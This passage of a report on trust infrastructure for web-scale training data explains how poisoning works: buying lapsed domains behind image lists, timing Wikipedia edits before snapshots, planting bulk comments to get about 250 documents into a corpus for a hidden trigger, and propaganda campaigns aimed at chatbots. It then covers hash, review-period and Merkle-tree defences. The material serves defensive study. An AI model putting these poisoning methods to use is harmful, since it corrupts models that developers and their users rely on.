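# Trust infrastructure for web-scale training data

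## What web-crawled datasets are and why they are taken on trust

A web-crawled dataset is a collection of text or images that software gathers by fetching pages across the open web, with little or no human selection. Developers train large AI models on these datasets, but users usually cannot check where an item came from, whether it has changed, or who handled it on the way. In May 2025, security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand published a joint information sheet, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). It advises organisations that cannot check the data themselves not to use web-crawled datasets "until some sort of trust infrastructure can be implemented", but does not describe that infrastructure. Broadly, trust infrastructure means the shared records, keys, checks and institutions that would let people rely on data they cannot inspect in full.

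Much of this data starts with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies part of the web every month and gives the copy away. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371.19 TiB of uncompressed content (a TiB is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Reading it nonstop at one page per second would take about 68 years. *common crawl checker*, a guide for website owners, cites a Mozilla audit which found that 64% of the large language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on Common Crawl data in some form. The figure is second-hand and covers older models, but it gives an idea of how widely the archive is used.

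Developers want such large datasets because larger models need more training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the study on which the agencies drew, cites scaling results from the language model Chinchilla. They imply that a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would need about 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, more than ten times what developers then used for models of that size. Nobody can vet that much text by hand. Developers accepted the loss of quality because neural networks tolerate random errors in their training data well, but they are much less tolerant of deliberate errors, and a tiny share of planted material can change what a model does.

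### One page on its way into a model

Suppose a beekeeping club has a web page on treating hives for mites that gives a dose and includes a photograph. The page would enter a web-crawled dataset by the ordinary route.

Common Crawl's crawler requests a page from a club's website and stores the bytes the server sends back. Anyone who later relies on that copy has to trust that the club still controlled its domain name when the page was fetched. Domain names are leased for short periods, as Carlini and colleagues explain, and if the club forgets to renew, anyone can buy the name and serve whatever they like from it. For each page, the crawl's index records the host, language, file type, fetch outcome and a pointer to the stored bytes, according to Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models. None of these entries identifies an author or indicates that a person has read the page.

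The crawler saves the bytes in a snapshot, a stored copy of web content as fetched at a given time. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 100,000 archive files for that month, totaling 84.78 TiB compressed, and a 5.84 TiB set with only the extracted text. People who download either set must trust that Common Crawl stored what the server sent, and those who use the text set must also trust that the extraction software left the text intact. Common Crawl now also mirrors crawls on Hugging Face as an experiment, and users of the mirror must trust Hugging Face as well.

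A curator (here, whoever compiles, keeps or publishes a dataset) then filters the crawl, removing duplicates, spam and pages that look badly written, and publishes the rest as a training corpus. Often another party judges the pages. For example, Common Crawl distributes labels from IBM's GneissWeb project that grade pages for quality and sort them by topic. The data consumer (whoever builds or runs an AI system on data they did not produce) has to trust the curator about which filters ran, with what settings, and on which crawl.

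Many image collections are index datasets, published as lists of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user must download the images. Carlini and colleagues write such a list as N pairs (url_i, c_i), where url_i is the address of an image and c_i its caption. The curator saw the image at time t_i, and the user downloads it at some later time t_i'. Unless the curator has added a check, the user cannot tell from the list whether the image has changed in between. If it has, the new image arrives under the old caption. The LAION-5B dataset has five billion such pairs, which stand for several hundred terabytes of images. Curators publish addresses instead of images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users must therefore trust whoever now controls each address, as well as the maintainers of the download program, who are often a third party.

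Finally, a developer trains a model on the data, and other organisations use the model without seeing that data, so they have only the developer's word for what it contained. The agencies advise them to ask developers to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. The word "known" makes this assurance much weaker, because a developer who has never checked the data can give it in good faith.

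Carlini and colleagues assumed in their study that every curator, maintainer and downloader behaves honestly. The datasets were still vulnerable because the websites that supplied the data were open to attack.

### Hashes, signatures, provenance and attestation

Proposals for doing better rest on a small stock of tools, which people easily confuse.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of data. It changes if any bit of the data changes, and in practice nobody can find other data with the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. If someone changes the club's dose from 5 ml to 50 ml, the page's hash will be completely different, and a user who has the old hash will notice the mismatch. The user will also see a mismatch if the club only corrects a comma.

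A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved particular data and that the data has not changed since. A beekeeping club, for example, can sign its web page with a private key that it keeps secret, and publish a matching public key that anybody can use to check the signature. The signature does not show who owns the key, so somebody else has to vouch that it belongs to the club.

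Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what people or programs did to it. For the mite page, it might show that the club published the page on 3 March, Common Crawl fetched it on 9 August, and a curator stripped its menus on 2 September. It wouldn't show whether the dose is right. *Public content provenance for organizations*, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, states clearly that provenance supplies facts about an item's history and leaves the reader to judge whether the item is true.

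An attestation is a signed statement by a named party or device that something is true. For example, a curator might sign the statement "we removed every page that this classifier scored below 0.5". The Canadian and British agencies compare the service to that of a notary, who checks who is signing, certifies and dates the document, and records the act in a register that others can consult. But they expect organisations that sign their own provenance records to see little improvement in trust.

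### The guidance of May 2025

Six bodies wrote the sheet: the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI for the United States, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote mainly for organisations that use AI in daily operations, such as defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies offer the sheet as advice, "as is" and without warranty, and NSA (2025) only encouraged organisations to adopt the practices when it announced the sheet.

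The agencies sort "web-scale" datasets into three kinds, by the way in which bad material gets in.

| Kind | Agencies' examples | Weak point | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated: a list of web addresses with captions | LAION-2B, COYO-700M | The content behind an address changes after the curator has listed it | Curators attach a hash to each item; users discard whatever fails to match |
| Collected: a periodic snapshot of a site with crowd-sourced content | Wikipedia | Someone edits a page just before the snapshot | Collectors randomise the order or freeze edits for review; users take only snapshots that a trusted party has verified |
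| Web-crawled: pages from across the open web | None named | Both of the above, with far less curation | Users accept an item only if many sites agree on it, and do their own due diligence |

Common Crawl is the obvious example for the empty cell. Carlini and colleagues grouped it with Wikipedia because both publish stored copies. The agencies instead divide datasets by whether anyone looks after the content, which seems more useful for questions of trust.

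Raw crawls are the hardest case because they lack what the defences for other datasets rely on. A picture on a curated list is not supposed to change, so a failed hash check is worth acting on. Wikipedia's pages change constantly, but its editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, and a delay before the snapshot gives them time to do it. The open web has no such editors and no original version that a curator once checked. Anyone can compute a hash of a page in Common Crawl's archive and use it to detect later tampering with the archive, but not to tell whether the page was sound when it was crawled.

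A page may also legitimately change by any amount. The agencies quote Carlini and colleagues, who wrote that web pages have "no realistic bound on the delta between versions" that could serve as a sign of trustworthiness. A newspaper replaces its front page by the evening. The beekeeping club may redesign its site, or close and let a bakery take over its domain name. Measuring the difference between two versions cannot distinguish these changes from a hostile takeover. Many pages would also have no earlier version to compare. About a third of the August 2026 crawl, 0.7 billion of its 2.14 billion pages, came from addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before.

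The agencies' warning is narrower than quotations of it suggest. They hold each organisation responsible for keeping malicious or inaccurate material out of the data it uses, and they recommend against web-crawled datasets only if an organisation lacks the resources for the necessary due diligence. A large laboratory with its own data team can therefore keep using such datasets. But elsewhere in the sheet the agencies concede that filtering at web scale is still a subject of research, that they cannot practically prescribe precise methods, and that the work is a matter of best effort. The organisations exempt from the warning therefore have no standard for judging whether they have done enough.

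The sheet does not define the key phrase. The phrase appears once more, in a list of techniques in the executive summary, but the matching entry in the body reads "trusted infrastructure" and concerns secure computing environments in which an organisation processes data it already has. The warning can hardly mean this, or at least not only this, because a secure environment would protect the mite page after it arrived but would do nothing about a dose that someone had altered a year earlier.

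### What the agencies have published since

The agencies seem not to have filled the gap, though several have written about related subjects. The closest is supply-chain guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which it updated in March 2026 and issued with the NSA, the British and New Zealand centres and four others. In the section on data, the agencies recommend reputable sources, quarantine and testing. They acknowledge that hashes and signatures only check that data matches its source, and so miss anything that happened before publication. Fuller methods, which would track every change to a dataset since its creation, are "in development". The agencies give the example of content credentials, signed metadata that is bound to a media file and states its origin and edits, but they name no system for web crawls.

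In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for an AI "software bill of materials", an inventory of the parts of an AI system. CISA and the British centre also took part in this work. For every dataset, the list includes a hash, a licence, a note of sensitive content and an account of provenance, and it gives web crawling as an example of a collection method. The elements are not mandatory, and a recipient would still need a way to check whether a supplier's account, such as "web crawling, then filtering", is true. The 2025 sheet remains the reference. For example, a recent trade article, ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, cites it on training data for defence systems.

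### Four questions inside one word

"Trust" covers several things at once, which is part of the difficulty. The May 2025 sheet uses a US intelligence community lexicon to define data integrity as the degree to which people can trust data because of its provenance, pedigree, lineage and conformity with business rules. For data in transit, the definition covers only whether anyone has changed the data unexpectedly. It is easier to treat trust as four separate questions.

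A hash can show whether the content has changed, but only relative to a reference copy that somebody has made and kept. A public, append-only log of hashes would make it harder to swap the reference unnoticed.

Signatures and provenance records can help a user identify the source of a page, but a user who knows the source may still have no reason to rely on the page.

Hashes and signatures can't show whether content is harmless and accurate, so a person or program has to examine the content itself. If the club's secretary typed 50 for 5, the page is authentic and unaltered but dangerous to bees. Content can also be accurate without being harmless, since the agencies warn of subtle edits that look valid to a human reviewer but affect how a machine interprets the data.

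The last question is whether a developer may use the material, given its licence, the personal data in it and the wishes of the people who made it. Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received, and a page from a site covered by one of those requests could pass every other test. The dataset entries in the G7 group's inventory cover the hash, the provenance and, through licence and sensitivity, much of the question of permission. No entry covers whether the content is harmless or true.

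## How web data can be altered before it reaches a training set

The agencies' warnings about web-scale datasets are based on the 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues. By then researchers had written hundreds of papers on data poisoning, the practice of placing material in training data to change how a model behaves. Most assumed that an attacker could already alter the training set and studied how much damage would follow. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside help could get altered material into a real dataset. They found two ways, one for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses and one for datasets built from scheduled copies of a site.

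### Split-view poisoning

In split-view poisoning, someone changes the content at a web address after a curator has listed it in an index dataset, so later users receive content the curator never saw. If the beekeeping club lets its domain name lapse, for example, a stranger can register it and replace the club's photograph, but not the caption, which is part of the published list. The stranger doesn't need to know when anyone will download the picture, because they control the address for as long as they pay for it.

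To find out how common expired, buyable domains were, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten image datasets in May and August 2022, each time from data centres in two places. They counted a name as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable only if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names held by squatters, which are slow and expensive to acquire. Then they worked out how much of each dataset a buyer could control by spending $1,000 as efficiently as possible.

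Between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images were buyable, depending on the dataset. A table in the revised paper, dated 2023, gives somewhat lower minimum figures, from 0.01% to 0.61%. Some of its rows are below, and the last column multiplies the buyable share by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Images for $1,000 (approx.) |
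|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

Older lists have decayed more, but the same money buys far more images in the large recent ones. Even a new list is vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out, 30 August 2022, $1,000 would already have bought 0.1% of its images. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting them, and some of the earliest domain names had lapsed in that time.

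The study's best-known figure is $60, the price of controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for a year at July 2023 registration prices. That share is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M, though not all of them would be useful to an attacker, who can't change the captions. The NSA repeated both the $60 and the $1,000 figures in 2025 without dating the prices. The share of images on expired domains rose as these lists aged, so it has probably grown since 2023, but six of the datasets have added hashes that let users detect a changed image.

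This attack affects only people who download the images after the domain has changed hands. Many of the lists were years old, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether people were still downloading the images. They bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned only an error message to visitors, and logged requests for twelve months from August 2022. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from general web crawlers and other visitors unrelated to the dataset. The researchers counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the listed images under their control and those images made up at least half of its requests. For CC-3M, this rule reduced the count from 2,401 IP addresses a month to 64.

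By this count, an attacker could have affected more than 800 downloads over six months (the authors do not explain why they give six months when the server ran for twelve). This is probably an undercount, since people who split a download across several machines would fail the test. The billion-image lists had fewer complete downloads than some smaller lists because many users take only a subset of them. The number of models that could have been affected is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the downloaders trained one.

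### What a thousand altered images did to a model

Buying a few thousand images would be pointless if they had no effect on the model. Earlier experiments had succeeded with datasets of about 3 million images, but the attacker in those experiments could also write the captions. Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on LAION-400M, which is more than 100 times larger, and left the captions unchanged. They altered the images only in their own copy, so nobody else received them.

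The model was a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text. If the same unrelated picture appears repeatedly beside captions that mention apples, the model may treat it as a picture of an apple. The authors aimed to make the model put a chosen picture in the wrong category and, in a separate attack, to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which relies on a CLIP model, flag a harmless picture as unsafe. For each targeted picture, they replaced 1,000 images, or about 0.00025% of the dataset. For each attack, they used only images from domains that would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

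The authors succeeded in 60% of cases with the first aim and in more than 90% with the second (the appendix gives 90%). These rates are rough because training is expensive, and the authors trained only one model, with ten targets for each aim, so 60% means six pictures out of ten. All twenty attacks shared that training run, so the data contained up to 20,000 altered images, about 0.005% of the total. Still, the experiment shows that fixed captions would not protect a dataset, because the authors could find enough suitable captions among the cheap domains.

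"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" looked for past attacks of this kind by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. It found no evidence of an attack. In CC-3M, for which the original images were available, only one domain with more than ten images fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a squatter who served advertisements. In LAION-400M, 183 million images had changed in some way by August 2022. A check of a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, found none that looked malicious. That check could have missed a careful alteration, because only numerical summaries of the original images were available. The search covered only these two datasets and ended in 2022.

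The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference raised the fair objection that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it exposes no new security flaw. The authors agreed that the attack depends on missing checks, but answered that every large dataset of the previous decade had lacked them, as had three more that appeared after the paper's first version.

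### Frontrunning poisoning

In the second attack, frontrunning poisoning, someone edits a page just before it is copied, so they need to control its content only briefly. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site and publishes complete snapshots instead. When Carlini and colleagues studied them, the English edition's snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors usually repair vandalism quickly, but if the snapshot program copies an article before they do, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently and reaches everyone who trains on it.

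The attack depends on a predictable schedule, because someone who edits at a random moment has little chance of hitting the right few minutes. A full snapshot of English Wikipedia took nearly a day, and the program copied the articles in the same order and at almost the same pace every time. An attacker could usually use the record of earlier snapshots to estimate, to within about half an hour, when the program would reach a particular article.

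They then used the edit history from January 2021 to June 2022 to measure how long bad edits last. Of the edits that were eventually reverted, editors undid about half within five minutes, but about 32% lasted more than an hour, and the average lifetime was 2.5 hours. An attacker whose timing is off by half an hour would therefore still succeed fairly often.

The authors estimated, for each article, the chance that a well-timed edit would end up in the snapshot. They counted an edit as a failure if it came after the earliest time the program might have copied the page. If it came in time, they reduced its chance of success by the probability that an editor would undo it before the latest time the program might have copied the page. The estimated chance of success averaged 6.5% across English Wikipedia.

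The 6.5% figure is closer to a 1 in 15 chance that a single malicious edit to an average article would be captured in a snapshot. NSA left out the researchers' qualifications when it wrote that malicious actors "would be able to successfully poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia". Poisoning that much would mean vandalising nearly all of the encyclopedia within a day, and Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals' IP addresses. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they chose the best timing with hindsight. They made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons, so the estimate has not been tested live. However, they allowed only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a particular page could try again at every snapshot.

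Smaller editions were often more exposed. The same analysis of 35 other languages gave poisoning rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of these editions were easier to poison than the English one. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, which makes the schedule easier to predict. The lowest rates may understate the risk, because snapshot times were hard to determine in editions with few edits, which made the minimum estimates very low. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia because they have less other text to choose from.

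### Comments on other people's pages

Carlini and colleagues measured weaknesses in lists of images and in Wikipedia. They thought that Common Crawl might have weaknesses similar to Wikipedia's but did not measure them. Wikipedia's share of training text has since shrunk. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus that consists mostly of Common Crawl pages. Altering 6.5% of the Wikipedia articles in Dolma 3 would affect only about 0.004% of its documents.

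A more recent measurement concerns the crawl itself. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections, through which a person can add text to a page that somebody else owns. They split the chance that a planted comment reaches a training set into three parts and multiplied them:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

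The first number is the share of 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release that had comments. The second is the share of planted comments that survived when software turned the page into plain text. The third is the share of those that then passed Dolma 3's filters, which remove pages that have odd patterns, are in other languages or are of low quality. The filters did not single out the planted text, since pages with ordinary comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

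A chance of 0.13% per page is small, but software can post comments in bulk. Graf and colleagues estimate from a simulation that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, which they consider feasible. Other researchers have found that 250 documents are enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. Graf and colleagues inserted text into saved copies of pages and posted comments only on their own test sites, so they could not tell whether the live sites would have blocked an automated comment. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's. Using the same method, they found that text in web advertisements almost never reaches a corpus like this, because it isn't in the page source that Common Crawl stores.

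Text planted in a training set may not affect the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data with planted passages that praised one company over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the praised company 71.5% of the time, up from 52.5%. Even at 0.001%, the figure rose to 63.7%. Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. The largest model then preferred the praised company 54.0% of the time, against 51.3% for a clean model. The test used only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so a gap that small may be noise.

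The effect faded more in the larger models than in the smallest one, which is mildly encouraging. But commercial models are far bigger than any of these, and a slight preference between car makers differs from a hidden trigger, so later training may not always remove such effects.

### Reported cases in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, researchers and journalists have reported several deliberate attempts to influence AI systems through the web. Most of their evidence comes from the answers of chatbots, many of which can search the web. These chatbots may repeat a false claim because it was in their training data or because they just fetched a page containing it. Only the first is training data poisoning. Repetition caused by search can stop as soon as the operator excludes the page from search. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to turn search off, or find the planted pages in the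 training data and preferably also compare the model with one trained without them. Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data or make that comparison.

The most prominent case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Russian articles in dozens of languages. *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the American Sunlight Project's follow-up to its February 2025 report, estimates that the network publishes more than 3 million articles a year. The project's researchers had found the sites so awkward for human readers that they suspected the articles were meant for another audience. They coined the term "LLM grooming" for the mass production of false stories meant to change what language models write. Their inference about the network's purpose is reasonable, but it does not show whether the articles got through any developer's filters.

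NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of cases. The test used 15 false stories, according to PSM's *Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою*, a Ukrainian account of the audit. The Swiss magazine PCtipp reported in *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* that seven of the chatbots cited articles from the network as sources. Because these chatbots linked to particular articles, they had most likely just retrieved them through search.

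Other tests give very different rates. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that chatbots cited the network in only 2 of 30 queries run by the German broadcaster NDR, even though NDR found that the network's German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately asked two models about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. It found that both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven answers out of ten. GDI too attributes this to search, because a chatbot finds only unreliable sites when no reliable outlet has covered a subject.

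Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) reached a similar conclusion in the largest of these studies, *LLM grooming, measured*. They collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. The rate did not rise as the election approached, and the researchers concluded that the differences came mainly from how the assistants retrieve pages. The American Sunlight Project has also estimated that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. This figure is rough because it was calculated by multiplying survey data on chatbot use by Google search interest and further estimates. It also includes answers regardless of what caused the influence, as the Latvian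 figures do.

Leaked documents provide better evidence of intent. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* relays Bloomberg's reporting on the documents, which came from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under American, British and EU sanctions. The agency planned to build imitations of Wikipedia and reference sites specifically so that crawlers would copy them into AI datasets. An operation aimed at Germany called for more than 200,000 web pages and set monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. These are only plans, and the agency has reason to promise a lot because it depends on such contracts.

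Lautman also describes an engineer's test in which three leading chatbots drew maps showing occupied Crimea as part of Russia. One likely reason is that a widely used open map database labels it that way. This may be the closest thing to a visible effect of web data on model output, but the label could have reached the maps through training or through mapping software the chatbots used. She regards it as part of the Russian campaign, though the test gives no evidence that anyone planted the label to influence AI.

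Poison Fountain is a public campaign, begun in January 2026, to poison training data. It asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to faulty code. Its organisers want to damage AI systems because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity. Because the site's owner serves the bad material, the attacker doesn't need a lapsed domain or a well-timed edit, and proof that a page came from its owner would not protect against this. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, wrote that it remained to be seen how many sites would take part and how easily AI companies could filter out the code.

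A Reddit group devoted to poisoning, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews credits such groups with once getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages the search engine has just found, so the false story could have appeared there without ever being in a model's training data.

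## Hashes, verified snapshots and public logs

Split-view and frontrunning poisoning both depend on when content changes. One response is to freeze the data first, so that everyone who uses a dataset can check that they have the same copy.

The best argument for starting with fixed data is that other checks are worth little without it. Suppose a laboratory spends a month screening a crawl for planted text and publishes its findings, which apply only to the bytes it examined. If another developer gets the same crawl from a mirror a year later and can't compare the two copies, they can't tell whether the findings apply to theirs. Fixed data also helps after an attack. When somebody finds a poisoned page, every developer can check whether their own copy contains it, and nobody can replace the page unnoticed to hide the problem.

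Fixing a dataset's exact contents also takes little labor or storage. Software can do it for billions of items because no one has to judge what they contain, and SHA-256 hashes for all 408 million images in LAION-400M would fill only about 13 GB.

### Checking images at download

The most direct way to fix an index dataset is to distribute the images themselves, as the curators of the YFCC100M collection did. Carlini and colleagues think this is unrealistic for most datasets because of the costs and legal concerns that led curators to publish addresses. They recommend publishing a hash beside each address instead.

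When the curator first fetches an image x_i, they compute h_i = H(x_i), where H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, and add h_i to the list. A user who later downloads x_i' from the same address computes H(x_i') and discards the image if the result differs from h_i. To pass this check, a stranger who had bought the beekeeping club's lapsed domain would need a different picture with the same hash as the club's photograph, which is practically impossible to find. The researchers call the protection against split-view poisoning perfect if the curator is honest and computed the hash before any attack.

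The timing of the hash is a problem for the large lists. LAION-400M's curators had not kept the original image files, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. By April 2022, five months after the list's release, 175 million of its images had changed in some way. If a stranger had taken over a domain before that download, the list would contain the hash of the stranger's picture, and the check would reject the original.

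Carlini and colleagues asked the maintainers of all ten datasets in their study to add SHA-256 hashes. Six now have them: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also wrote an option for the download program img2dataset that checks each image as it arrives. That program made about three quarters of the requests to the domains they had bought.

Publishing hashes helps only if the download software checks them. Two older collections of face photographs, PubFig and FaceScrub, had hashes but no official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial scripts for each. Ten of the twelve scripts could not check the hashes and accepted whatever the websites sent. The other two, one for each dataset, could check them, but PubFig users had to run the check as a separate step.

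Before the study, LAION-5B's curators had released a version with hashes, but they had hashed the text of each web address and caption rather than the images, so an altered image would have passed the check. Three more datasets (MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) came out in 2023 without image hashes, even though the researchers had already published their warning.

Nobody seems to have repeated this survey since 2023, so it is unclear how many newer image lists include hashes or how many users turn the check on. In May 2025, the security agencies' main advice for curated datasets was to use hashes, so they evidently did not consider the matter settled.

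### What the check throws away

A hash check works well only if harmless content stays exactly the same. To measure how often it does, Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC-3M image files, downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses served in 2023.

| CC-3M images | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original download, 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
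| Online with a matching hash | 1.1 million | 33% |
| Online but changed | 1.8 million | 55% |

A user who enforced the check in 2023 would have discarded about 62% of the images still online. If the rate of loss was steady, the usable part of the dataset shrank by about a fifth every year.

The hash check would have removed 1.8 million images from CC-3M, almost all of them probably harmless. The researchers' search for past attacks on the dataset found only a squatter's domain full of advertisements. Websites often re-encode, crop or resize their images, or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes produces a new hash. Developers who want as much data as possible therefore have a reason to leave the check off.

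A perceptual hash function gives pictures that look alike the same fingerprint, or nearly the same, so a resized photograph still passes. COYO-700M comes with hashes of this kind. Unlike a cryptographic hash function, however, a perceptual one must, by design, give many different files the same result. An attacker who knows the function can slightly adjust the pixels of a poisoned picture until its fingerprint matches that of the club's photograph.

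Carlini and colleagues cite several earlier attacks on perceptual hashes and conclude that switching to these hashes would not meaningfully prevent poisoning. They would still catch a squatter's advertisement, so they help keep a dataset clean when nobody is trying to evade them. The researchers left open whether some looser check could tolerate ordinary edits and still resist an attacker.

The losses arise because the curator keeps only the hash of an image that somebody else hosts. Hashes work much better for an archive that stores the content itself than for a list of addresses. When the beekeeping club redesigns its site, Common Crawl's stored copy of the old page doesn't change, so a failed check means that someone has altered or damaged the copy.

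### Giving editors time before a snapshot

Hashing a Wikipedia snapshot does not prevent frontrunning, because the hash would cover the vandalised text along with the rest. The defence has to come before the snapshot is final, and Carlini and colleagues suggest two ways to do this.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order instead of by article number. An attacker then can't predict when the program will reach a page and has to keep the false text in place until it does. If editors take an average time Δ to remove vandalism and the snapshot run lasts L hours, the protected share of articles is 1 − Δ/L. With the measured average of 2.5 hours and a run of 24 hours, this gives

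1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896,

which the researchers report as 89.5%. English Wikipedia's snapshot already takes nearly a day, so the change would cost little time. The figure assumes that the attacker makes one edit at a random moment and does not use other accounts to restore it after an editor has removed it. An attacker willing to open ten accounts would do better.

How much a random order would improve on today's snapshots is unknown. The 10% or so of articles left exposed can't be compared directly with the 6.5% average success rate estimated for the attack on today's snapshots, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate and nobody has calculated the attack's success against a random order in the same way.

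The other defence is a review period. Wikipedia would make a provisional copy of each article, hold it for a day or so, apply any corrections trusted moderators made in that time, and then publish the snapshot. It would have to ignore corrections from everyone else, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Editors catch about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would let through about a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute one. The remaining vandalism would tend to be in articles with little activity and in languages with few moderators. A series of small edits that each look valid to a human reader might survive any waiting period.

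Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. Carlini and colleagues name the image datasets that followed their advice but report no change to Wikipedia's snapshots. It is unclear whether Wikimedia has adopted either defence since.

Neither idea would do much for Common Crawl. The open web has no moderators who could use a waiting period, and a random order doesn't stop an attacker who can leave a page altered for as long as they like. Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl ran from 7 to 25 July, and the owner of a website, or someone whose comment on a neglected blog nobody deletes, can easily leave altered text up for all 19 days.

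### One fingerprint for two billion pages

The publisher of a snapshot needs to give people a practical way to check it. A list of 32-byte hashes for the 2.16 billion pages of the October 2026 crawl would take up about 69 GB, which is small compared with the crawl but awkward for someone who wants to check one page. A single hash of the whole crawl would take up only 32 bytes, but a user would need all 371 TiB of content to recompute it.

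A Merkle tree combines the advantages of both. It is a way of hashing hashes in pairs until only one is left. Take a crawl of four pages with hashes h1, h2, h3 and h4, and write ‖ for placing one hash after another:

a = H(h1 ‖ h2)
b = H(h3 ‖ h4)
root = H(a ‖ b)

The publisher announces only the root. Suppose the beekeeping club's mite page is the third page. To prove that it belongs to the crawl, the publisher sends the user two hashes, h4 and a. The user hashes their copy of the page to get h3, combines it with h4 to get b, and combines a with b. If the result equals the announced root, the user has the right page. If someone has changed the dose from 5 ml to 50 ml, h3 changes, and so do b and the computed root. Nobody can find false values for h4 and a that correct the mismatch without breaking the hash function.

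Every doubling of the crawl adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Thirty-one levels cover 2^31 pages, or about 2.147 billion, which is slightly too few for the October crawl, so the tree needs 32. A proof then contains at most 32 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,024 bytes, which a phone could check almost instantly.

Someone still has to store the 69 GB of page hashes to produce the proofs, but users don't need to trust that party, because a false proof fails verification. The worst it can do is refuse to answer, and then anyone with a copy of the hashes can take over.

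### From a published root to a public log

Users also need to be sure they have the right root. If the same website hosts a dataset and its root, an intruder can replace both, and the altered dataset will pass every check.

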